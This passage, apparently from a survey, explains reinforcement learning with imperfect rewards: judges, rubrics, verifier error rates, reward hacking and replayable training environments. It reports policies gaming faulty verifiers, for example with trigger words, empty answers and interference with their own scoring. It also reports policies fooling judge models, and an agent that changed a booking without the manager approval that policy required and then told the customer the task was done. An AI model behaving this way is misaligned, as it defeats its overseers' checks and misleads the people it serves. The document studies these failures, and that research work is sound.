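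JEPO, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses this idea. Its name refers to Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of their average. Suppose one line of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is −1.61, while the logarithm of their average is −1.39. JEPO raises the average of the logarithms, which is easy to estimate from sampled reasoning. Because this is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average, raising it tends to raise the latter too.

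Long answers are a problem because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability below one in a billion. *RLPR* (2025) uses the probabilities of individual tokens instead, so the reward does not shrink as the answer gets longer.

Likelihood rewards can use any text with a known good ending, such as a published proof, but they reward reasoning that leads to that particular ending. If a theorem has two proofs, a policy that finds the one not used as the reference gets a low reward for correct work. A judge that compares answers with the reference too strictly has the same problem. Reference answers are also a poor guide for essays, which can be good in very different ways. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that in professional fields such as law, experts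 may dispute the reference answer itself.

### When judging is easier than producing

All these methods except likelihood rewards need a judge, and the judge is often no more capable than the policy. They can still work if a model recognises a good answer more reliably than it writes one. For example, a writer has to find a good story among an enormous number of possible ones, while a reader only has to compare the stories already written.

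Motwani and colleagues measure this gap by letting a model write several answers and choose the best. The gap is the average quality of the chosen answer minus the average quality of a single answer. For two answers, and a judge that is equally reliable on large and small differences,

gap = (average difference in quality) × (share of correct choices − ½)

If the two answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gap is zero if all the answers are equally good or if the judge can only guess. If the policy learns to write answers that mislead the judge, the judge picks the better answer less than half the time and training makes the answers worse.

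In the experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote several drafts of a story for the same prompt and picked one by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred the chosen draft to a single draft more than half the time, even when Qwen3-4B had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The gap is smaller when the judge needs the same knowledge as the writer. A model that doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together will leave out the warning and won't notice when it's missing. Long proofs are also hard to judge, because one false step makes a proof invalid. The judge has to follow every step, and a smoothly written error is easy to miss. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes how the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical reasoning, tries to address this by also evaluating whether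 the judge's criticism is justified.

Dash and colleagues show that self-judgment can achieve little without such safeguards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions, using a judge model and a checklist for each request. A program then measured the true success rate on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests.

The success rate rose from 73.9% to 85.0% when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, compared with 88.9% when the program supplied the reward. It barely changed, at 73.8%, when the judge was a fixed copy of the starting policy. When the policy judged its own answers and the judge changed along with it, the rate fell to 55.1% within 400 steps. Training could raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge approve more of them, and the judge drifted towards approving almost everything.

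To prevent this, Soft-SVeRL also trains the model to judge examples whose correct verdicts are known, takes several votes on each criterion, and penalises approval of answers that failed. The success rate then reached 77.0% after 100 steps, 3.1 points above the start. The method still relied on labelled examples from outside the model, and on this task the better outside judge produced a much larger gain of 11.1 points.

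### Creative writing

Stories are a harder test than instructions because even expert human judges agree only moderately about them. Fixed rubrics can also be unreliable rewards for stories. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using one as the reward, the reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

To find out why, they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality rose for about 100 steps and then declined, because the policy was improving on the rewarded criterion at the expense of other qualities.

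Rubric Curriculum RL adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with three criteria the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. For each criterion, an unchanging copy of the starting model judges every story against the others written for the same prompt, and the story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of eight, a story that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or about 0.71. The average score in a group is always one half, so the policy cannot raise every score at once by writing what the judge prefers.

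Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of cases. This is good evidence of improvement over the starting model, but the annotators did not compare the method with a fixed rubric. For that comparison there are only automatic measures:

| Measure | Starting model | Fixed rubric | Rubric Curriculum RL |
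|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the starting model, judged by GPT-5.2 | | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Share of the original entropy kept | | 73% | 93% |
| Repeated-phrase score (lower is better) | 11.51 | 13.58 | 7.52 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it falls, the model's word choices become more predictable. Training on the fixed rubric therefore reduced variety, and it also led to stray symbols or foreign words in the middle of a story. Gradually adding criteria avoided most of this loss of variety and made phrases less repetitive than before training.

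These measures capture variety in wording but little of the variety in ideas. A model could write well-phrased stories that all have the same plot, and each could still beat the starting model's story. The automatic judges also gave different estimates of the size of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but its rubric score for them was slightly lower, at 40.0 compared with 40.8 for the starting model's stories.

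Comparisons were more useful for stories than for medical advice. On HealthBench, the full method raised the starting model's score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for a version that scored each answer separately. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can decide fairly definitely whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but the clarity of a plot is a matter of degree, so comparing it with another story helps.

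Choosing the better of two stories is easier for a judge than deciding whether one answer is good enough. This also helps explain how a policy could learn to write better stories from a frozen copy of itself, although a similar setup taught Cohere's model nothing about following instructions. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the form of judgment may not be the only reason for the different results.

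### What rubrics leave out

Yang and colleagues tested whether rubrics capture what experts value in legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, prompting it for three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored some documents with a rubric and compared others in pairs. The comparisons scored 0.908 on average and the rubrics 0.150, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Comparing documents also took less than half as long as scoring them with a rubric.

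The two methods differed less on individual judgments. A single comparison agreed with the intended order about 67% of the time, and rubric scores about 54%, which is close to guessing. Many slightly reliable judgments, combined, give an accurate ranking, and for the same reason a noisy judge can still be useful in training.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, notes that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded work. The prompts also made every aspect of a document better or worse together, which favours judging by overall impression. Real memos differ in which legal issues they cover, which a rubric detects well. On US law exams, a judge that compared answers using a rubric did as well as one that scored each answer by rubric. So the lawyers recognised qualities that these rubrics missed, but better rubrics might have included some of them.

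A rubric has to cover expectations so obvious that users never state them. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark for research reports in which 39.4% of the criteria were of this kind. People spent more than 2,800 hours writing its roughly 2,500 criteria. Their survey also cites a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some measure of quality that the list fails to track entirely. The proof does not show that anyone cares about that measure, so it is less damaging than it sounds. A rubric written for one question also has much less to cover than a list meant for every task.

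Originality is harder to assess with a list of criteria. It depends on what other people have already written, but the judge sees only a few stories from the same model. An unusual story may also fail criteria that describe what good stories usually do.

A rubric also can't measure whether advice worked. The warfarin rubric rewards a warning about bleeding because physicians expect it to prevent harm, but the score doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers. Likewise, a rubric for a legal brief doesn't measure whether the brief wins the case. Winning would be a poor reward even if the result were available at once, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. An answer can therefore satisfy a carefully written rubric without achieving what the user wanted. In one business study that Chen and colleagues describe, criteria related to users' trust predicted whether conversations led to sales,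 while criteria for technical ability did not.

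## How wrong can the reward be before training fails?

Every verifier makes mistakes, including automatic ones. A false positive is a bad attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good attempt that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

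Whether training fails depends only partly on how often the reward is wrong. Training can work despite a lot of random error, but it may fail if the policy can learn to trigger even a small error.

### Random errors

Suppose the verifier passes a bad attempt with probability a and fails a good one with probability b, whatever the attempt says. A good attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a bad one earns an average of a. The gap between them is

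(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier gives every correct attempt a reward of 1 and every incorrect one 0, so the gap between their average rewards is 1. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct attempts average 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1, so 70% of the gap remains. By the same calculation, the rule-based checker on MATH-500 keeps about 90% of the gap and the language model checker keeps about 50%.

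Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of this number determines whether training improves the policy or makes it worse. When it is positive, good attempts still score higher on average, so training makes them more likely. At zero, good and bad attempts score the same on average, so training favours neither. Below zero, bad attempts score higher and the policy gets worse. The team tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

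The result holds even when most of the rewards go to bad attempts. Suppose 10 attempts in 100 are good. At the same error rates, the verifier passes 8 of the good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Training still pushes the model toward good attempts, because a good attempt has an 80% chance of a reward and a bad one has a 10% chance. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors increase here, so the gap in advantage between good and bad attempts is 56% of what it would be with an error-free verifier.

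Learning does slow down, sometimes by a lot. If about half the attempts succeed, detecting a choice that helps slightly takes about twice as many attempts when the gap is 0.7 as when it is 1 (1/0.7² ≈ 2). The slowdown can be larger late in training. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the share of bad attempts eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the verifier never rejects a good attempt, but only as the inverse of training time if it sometimes does. With such a verifier, cutting the share of bad attempts to a tenth takes ten times as long, instead of about three times.

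In theory, the policy reaches the same final accuracy whether most reward errors are false negatives or false positives, but real runs stop before reaching it. Gupta and Joshi report that, with 30% of the gap left, the Python model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

The damage also depends on how the errors are spread across attempts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct tests, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three points. Reversing a group flips the sign of all its advantages, so the reversed 20% cancel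 the effect of another 20%, leaving 60% of the push in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10%.

Some models tolerate much less error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. At that error rate, the formula still leaves 40% of the gap and predicts only slower learning.

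### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that a and b are fixed, but training changes them if the errors depend on what the policy writes. Suppose a judge passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, and the policy uses the phrase in 2% of its attempts. The false-positive rate is about 2%, so the formula leaves 98% of the gap. But an attempt with the phrase always earns the reward, so training makes the phrase more common and the false-positive rate rises. Once every attempt contains the phrase, all scores in a group are equal and learning stops.

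*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers with such faults on adding and subtracting long decimals, a task where the true score could also be computed. With correct rewards, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the verifier also passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The word "Certainly" usually opened an answer that showed ordinary working, so the policy kept doing some arithmetic. "Python" appeared in answers where the model wrote code it couldn't run and then made up a result. In further tests with three-token phrases, initially common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and to a plateau if they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

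A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse policy. When Egashira and colleagues had a verifier accept answers slightly above or below the correct value, training stalled. They then accepted near misses on one side only, which let fewer wrong answers through but produced a worse policy, probably because it learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, even when they were very common. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones, but the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and its arithmetic then improved. The exception is a verifier that rejects every answer on some subject, because the policy then gets no signal about that subject.

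### Cheap judges for medicine, law and finance

Real judges make both kinds of error at once, so it is hard to say in advance how good a judge needs to be. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues report the largest test so far of judges in professional fields, which used more than 11,000 GPU-hours. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench's medical conversations. They also trained the largest model on PRBench, which uses rubrics in much the same way to score legal and financial tasks.

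The researchers screened 52 language models as judges and picked 12 to supply rewards. They used three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as the reference to measure each judge's accuracy and to score the trained policies.

Gemma 4 26B, a freely downloadable Google model, averaged 1 point out of 100 behind the best judge in each comparison and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate left an average gap of 2.7 points, but the gap was 6.2 points on the full mixture of medical tasks, where the policy got less than half of the available improvement.

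These are some of the scores on the hard medical tasks, where 1 is a perfect answer:

| Judge used in training | Accuracy against the reference | Gap left (1 − a − b) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
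| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The values in the gap column are approximate and follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Plesner and colleagues published for each judge. The judge LFM2 24B was only slightly better than chance, so the formula predicts its poor results. The smallest policy trained with it ended up writing answers about one token long.

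Qwen3 8B left almost as much of the gap as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every policy trained with it as the judge finished worse than it began. The 8B policy was judging its own answers, which had also failed when Cohere's model judged its own answers to instructions. But the two smaller policies also got worse with this judge, so self-judging can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not find the cause, and the problem did not show up in the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

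The reference judges were also language models, so a policy that learned to exploit a bias they share with the judge used in training would appear to have improved. All three reference judges agreed on 81.5% of criteria. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

There are other reasons to read "good enough" narrowly. Nobody trained a policy with one of the reference judges, so the study doesn't show whether expensive grading would have done better. The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, and without controlled repeats, a gap of a point or two could be chance. They also didn't test for reward hacking. On the legal and financial tasks, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge. The added text could be useful detail or padding.

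### Why random rewards sometimes helped

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. A reward decided by a coin toss has a = b = ½, so the gap is zero and the policy should have learned nothing. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with the random or wrong-answer rewards.

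The Qwen model often wrote Python in its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to clipping, which limits how much each GRPO update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often, which in this case was useful.

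Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it wrote out the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this at all. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady gains. Part of the original improvement also came from the model getting used to the prompt format, since before training it scored far better without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found signs of memorisation in Qwen models and none in Llama or OLMo.

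Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that clipping alone is too weak to teach a model anything, and they report that random rewards improved Llama models too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama benefited on only two of the task types tested. Memorisation looks like the largest factor in the original result. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model, the flawed rewards in the Washington experiments changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

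So a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward works. This problem affects most of the research on verifier errors, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Reward hacking usually begins when a policy stumbles on a fault in the verifier and training reinforces the behaviour. Over-optimization is the wider pattern in which the reward keeps rising after the quality of the work has stopped improving or started to fall. Gupta and Joshi collect measured cases from 2025 and 2026:

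- With one language model as judge, 94% of the policy's outputs turned into a bare heading with no answer under it.
- With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.
- A logic benchmark asked for general rules but checked only the labels they predicted. One trained model simply listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks.
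- In a coding experiment where the policy could interfere with its own scoring, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and really solved 1.2% of the problems.

Rubrics fail more gradually. In one medical experiment with a weak judge, answers failed to meet 39% of the criteria they were newly credited with, and this share grew to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented this, but when other models compared whole answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge can't fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria. In another study, policies trained against judges that reason before deciding also learned to fool the stronger model meant to measure their true quality, so any result that relies on a model to evaluate answers calls for caution.

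Models don't always exploit a faulty verifier. In one experiment, test suites that wrongly passed some programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on new problems. Across 13 leading models using software tools, the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from zero to 22.3%.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, thinks the problem could become catastrophic. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*, quotes him as telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The measured cases support the claim that models learn to game the grading, but they come mostly from small models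 and artificial faults, so they can't show how likely a takeover is.

In a 2026 survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal take the more optimistic view that automatic checks largely remove the problem, because a policy can't persuade a compiler or proof checker to accept bad work. Gupta and Joshi object that the check may still test the wrong property, as in the logic benchmark or when a Lean statement misrepresents the problem.

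### Defences and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to fix the verifier. Hiding the tests from the policy stops it from writing code that handles only those cases, but the tests still have to be thorough. When researchers gave one set of programming exercises 80 times as many tests, measured success fell by as much as 28.9%. Repairs can take little work. Correcting the 18 worst test suites in another set removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, and tightening the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% without reducing legitimate successes. But somebody has to repair each environment's verifier separately, and using a language model to do it is risky, since in one audit 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective.

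Giving a judge less information can also reduce reward errors. Yu and colleagues use a model to extract a value from the policy's answer, and they hide the correct value from that model because it might otherwise copy it and attribute it to the policy. In audits, they found fewer exploitable false positives and no loss of accuracy.

Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes, though a developer still has to pay for all nine. Retraining a judge on its known weaknesses worked better. In one experiment, it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but another search then found new inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

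Changing the rubric during training gives the policy less time to exploit any one criterion. Motwani and colleagues added a criterion every 100 steps when they trained a model to write stories. That may be too slow for some flaws in a judge. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited six, the quickest after 68 steps. Updating the rubric more often means writing and checking more criteria.

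Developers can also limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point, either with a penalty or by stopping early, as DeepSeek-AI did when it used its reward model for only 400 steps. This makes unusual exploits harder to reach but also limits real improvement. With a drift penalty, even random errors in the reward can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. In one set of experiments with a penalty, a fixed training length and no clipping, random errors lowered final accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

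If the verifier's error rates are known, the training update can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model recheck some rejected answers. With real verifiers, the correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. It failed when wrong answer keys were built from the model's own mistakes. Nobody has tried it against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

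Only seven of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. In one of them, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one for some of the steps. When they did this on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the correct verifier on every second step, which would be expensive if that verifier were a doctor or a lawyer. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger word, though now alongside correct working.

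## What if the task cannot be repeated thousands of times?

Even a perfectly accurate reward is of little use if the policy can earn it only a few times. A simple calculation gives the largest number of attempts a developer could collect:

attempts per year = parallel copies × (one year / length of one attempt)

A thousand software containers running one-minute tasks produce about 526 million attempts a year, while ten firms judged on quarterly results produce 40. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take the containers four days and the firms about 130,000 years.

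Other tasks fall in between. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes to do a long office task on a computer. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which real robot arms typically took four minutes to stand three bottles upright.

| Task | Copies | Length of an attempt | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming task | 1,000 | 1 minute | 526 million |
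| Long office task on a computer | 1,000 | 40 minutes | 13 million |
| Standing up bottles with a robot arm | 10 | 4 minutes | 1.3 million |
| Running a firm for a quarter | 10 | 3 months | 40 |

The figure for robots is optimistic because it leaves out downtime and the time needed to knock the bottles over again between attempts. The figure for firms is also optimistic, because GRPO compares attempts that start from the same state, and ten firms have different customers, staff and debts. The database example took about 500 attempts to identify one decisive choice, and even ten identical firms would need more than 12 years to produce that many.

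### Patel's argument about computer use

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. By "grindable" he means that the task can be replayed in a simulator that always responds the same way.

Patel's evidence was computer use, which means operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The results are easy to check, such as whether an item was ordered. Yet he thought progress had been much slower than in mathematics and programming. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but can't send them all through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. The alternative was to build copies of Amazon, Gmail and Slack, which took a lot of manual work.

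Patel thinks this matters so much because models need far more practice than people do. His rough guess is that they are a millionth as efficient as humans in training. He names two other possible causes of the slow progress: pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and video fills up the context window (the text and images a model can take in at once) far faster than text.

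Recent scores make the original puzzle look smaller, because by the time Patel wrote, agents were no longer much worse at short tasks done by clicking than at those done by typing. OSWorld-Verified is a set of 361 short tasks on a Linux computer. GPT-5.4 completed 75% of them in March 2026, compared with 72.4% for people, according to Future Humanism (2026). By June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 85.0%, and R&D World (2026) lists its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work by typing commands, as 88.0%. The best agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2% by August.

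Longer tasks fit his description better. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, with about 27 checkpoints each. In July 2026, the best model fully completed only 20.6% of them, according to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that work without an internet connection. But that score gives partial credit for each checkpoint, so most of the gap could come from the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% by the same measure and took nearly twice as long.

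Steelman Labs called larger models and more computation a dead end because agents mostly avoid the interface instead of learning to operate it. The best result it cited on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work on computers, was 26.2%. Two months later, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures may come from different set-ups, but the approach was at least not close to its limit.

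The failures that remain give some evidence on Patel's explanations. *OSWorld2.0* finds that agents seldom fail at basic control of the screen. More often they lose track of a constraint, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask, or skip the final check. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of visual training data is the main obstacle on long tasks. It fits better with the explanation about context, since an agent whose context is full of screenshots could easily lose track of an early instruction.

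Vision still mattered. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found clicking errors among their characteristic failures. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right control in a screenshot, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%, so the model that did better on long tasks also had better vision.

Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could write the copies of websites itself. It did, so the obstacle was temporary for computer use, as he predicted. But the scores can't confirm his explanation, because OpenAI hasn't published how much of GPT-6 Astra's training took place in such copies. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents were still well behind people in November on long jobs across six kinds of device and platform.

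### How developers build replayable environments

A container is enough to make terminal work repeatable, as it is for bug fixing. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, bases 80% of the reward on passing tests and 20% on speed. CAMEL-AI's *SETA* released 400 synthetic terminal tasks and used 260 of them to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

Programs with windows and menus need a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can restore to a saved state. *OSWorld* cut a full round of tests to under an hour by using rented cloud machines. A website that someone else runs can't be restored this way, so developers have to copy both its pages and the database behind them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for web browsing and spreadsheets.

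Many jobs also involve another person, so some environments include a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer. ThinkingBox, which Microsoft researchers developed with several universities, uses simulated users in customer service and internal support tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 test tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. The simulated user opens with a fixed request and reveals certain facts only if the agent asks. In the retail tasks, the agent can use 33 tools, and the company's policy is 945 words long.

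These businesses are tiny. The retail database has 86 rows, and the largest of the five has 231. The simulated users also cooperate and never change their minds. A policy could do well here and still struggle with an angry customer or a database full of duplicate records.

A *learned world model* predicts how the environment would respond, so the policy can practise without a real website or machine. However, the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In Microsoft Research's *ECHO Terminal Agents Learn World Models for Free*, the agent also learns as it practises by predicting the terminal's responses, which GRPO normally ignores.

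AI can also write the environments. Li and colleagues cite Agent World Model, a project that generates working environments with their own databases. Patel points out that rebuilding a complex application is good programming practice, so a developer could train a coding model on this task and get the clone as a by-product. Somebody still has to make sure the checks are right, and language models have a poor record of writing them.

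### Rewarding the final state of the records

In November 2026, Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reported the results of training with rewards from ThinkingBox. One test task shows why the reward does not depend on what the agent tells the customer. A traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model, changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, and told the traveller that everything was done.

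ThinkingBox instead compares the final records with the correct ones. Each task has several checks, c₁ to cₘ, which equal 1 if the records pass and 0 if they fail, and the reward is their product:

reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check makes the reward 0. The agent may reach the right result in any way, but it gets no reward if it also changes a record it should have left alone. A few tasks also have a judge model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent told the customer that a preference was not guaranteed.

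In about two-thirds of the failed attempts across 12 models, the agent had changed some record, received no error in its last step, and ended with a message that sounded as if the task was finished. A reward based on the conversation could have accepted many of these attempts.

To choose training tasks, the researchers first had GPT-5.4 try each candidate to see whether it was solvable, then had Qwen try it several times. They kept the 187 tasks where Qwen's estimated chance of success was between 8% and 90%. The 507 test tasks involved different businesses and policies. Training took 50 steps on 24 H100 processors, with 18 groups of eight attempts per step. That made 7,200 attempts, not counting those in groups that the researchers discarded and replaced.

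A benchmark attempt cost about nine cents at list prices, so 7,200 attempts would cost around $660, excluding the updates, the simulated users and the judge. Ten firms reporting quarterly would take 180 years to produce 7,200 reports.

| Measure on the 507 test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
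| Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | 453 | 446 |
| Inference cost per task passed in all 20 attempts | $24.36 | $8.00 |

The trained Qwen model left the hotel booking alone in all 20 attempts, though one attempt failed because a tag was missing. Its average pass rate was higher than GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, more than twice as many as the trained model.

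Training made Qwen more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but slightly reduced the number it could do at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. Microsoft's result is good evidence that a replayable office environment can supply a useful reward, and that the gains carry over to new companies and policies. But the training and test tasks share the same style, method of simulating customers and kind of grading, and Microsoft has not measured whether the trained model does better with real customers.

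Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a packaged version that other developers can use. This version hides the customer's private facts, the passwords and the grading code from the policy, which prevents some obvious kinds of cheating. It also reports system failures separately from wrong answers.

### Training robots in simulation

A robot arm can't move a thousand times faster to get more practice, and somebody has to put the objects back after each failure. Developers therefore often train robots in a physics simulator, which calculates how objects move and collide. The simulator can run many copies of the task at once and reset each one instantly.

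A policy trained in simulation usually does worse on a real machine. A simulator only approximates friction, the softness of objects, the delay in motors and the noise in camera images. If it makes a cup slightly too sticky, the policy may learn a grip that drops real cups. Developers try to prevent this by varying friction, weight and lighting between attempts, so that the policy can't depend on any one value. Y Combinator's profile of Robocurve says that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real machines. Robocurve sells real-world robot testing, so it has an interest in this claim, but few roboticists would disagree.

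Simulation seems to work best for walking. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) note in *Claude plays robotics* that ready-made walking policies exist for most commercial four-legged robots. They also gave language models a processor and four hours to train their own walking policies in simulation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the best ones.

When the same study let language models move a simulated arm directly, they completed kitchen tasks in at most 5.5% of attempts. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulator while the models generated each decision, because real-time control of the legged robots would take about 83 decisions a second and the models managed fewer than one. Models did better when supervising a policy trained to control the arm, but they usually made that policy's results slightly worse.

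That was in July 2026. By November, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 74.8% of attempts on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA test with simulated robots, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised robot model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%, although NVIDIA did not run that model itself. OpenAI has since merged its robotics team into its main research and product groups.

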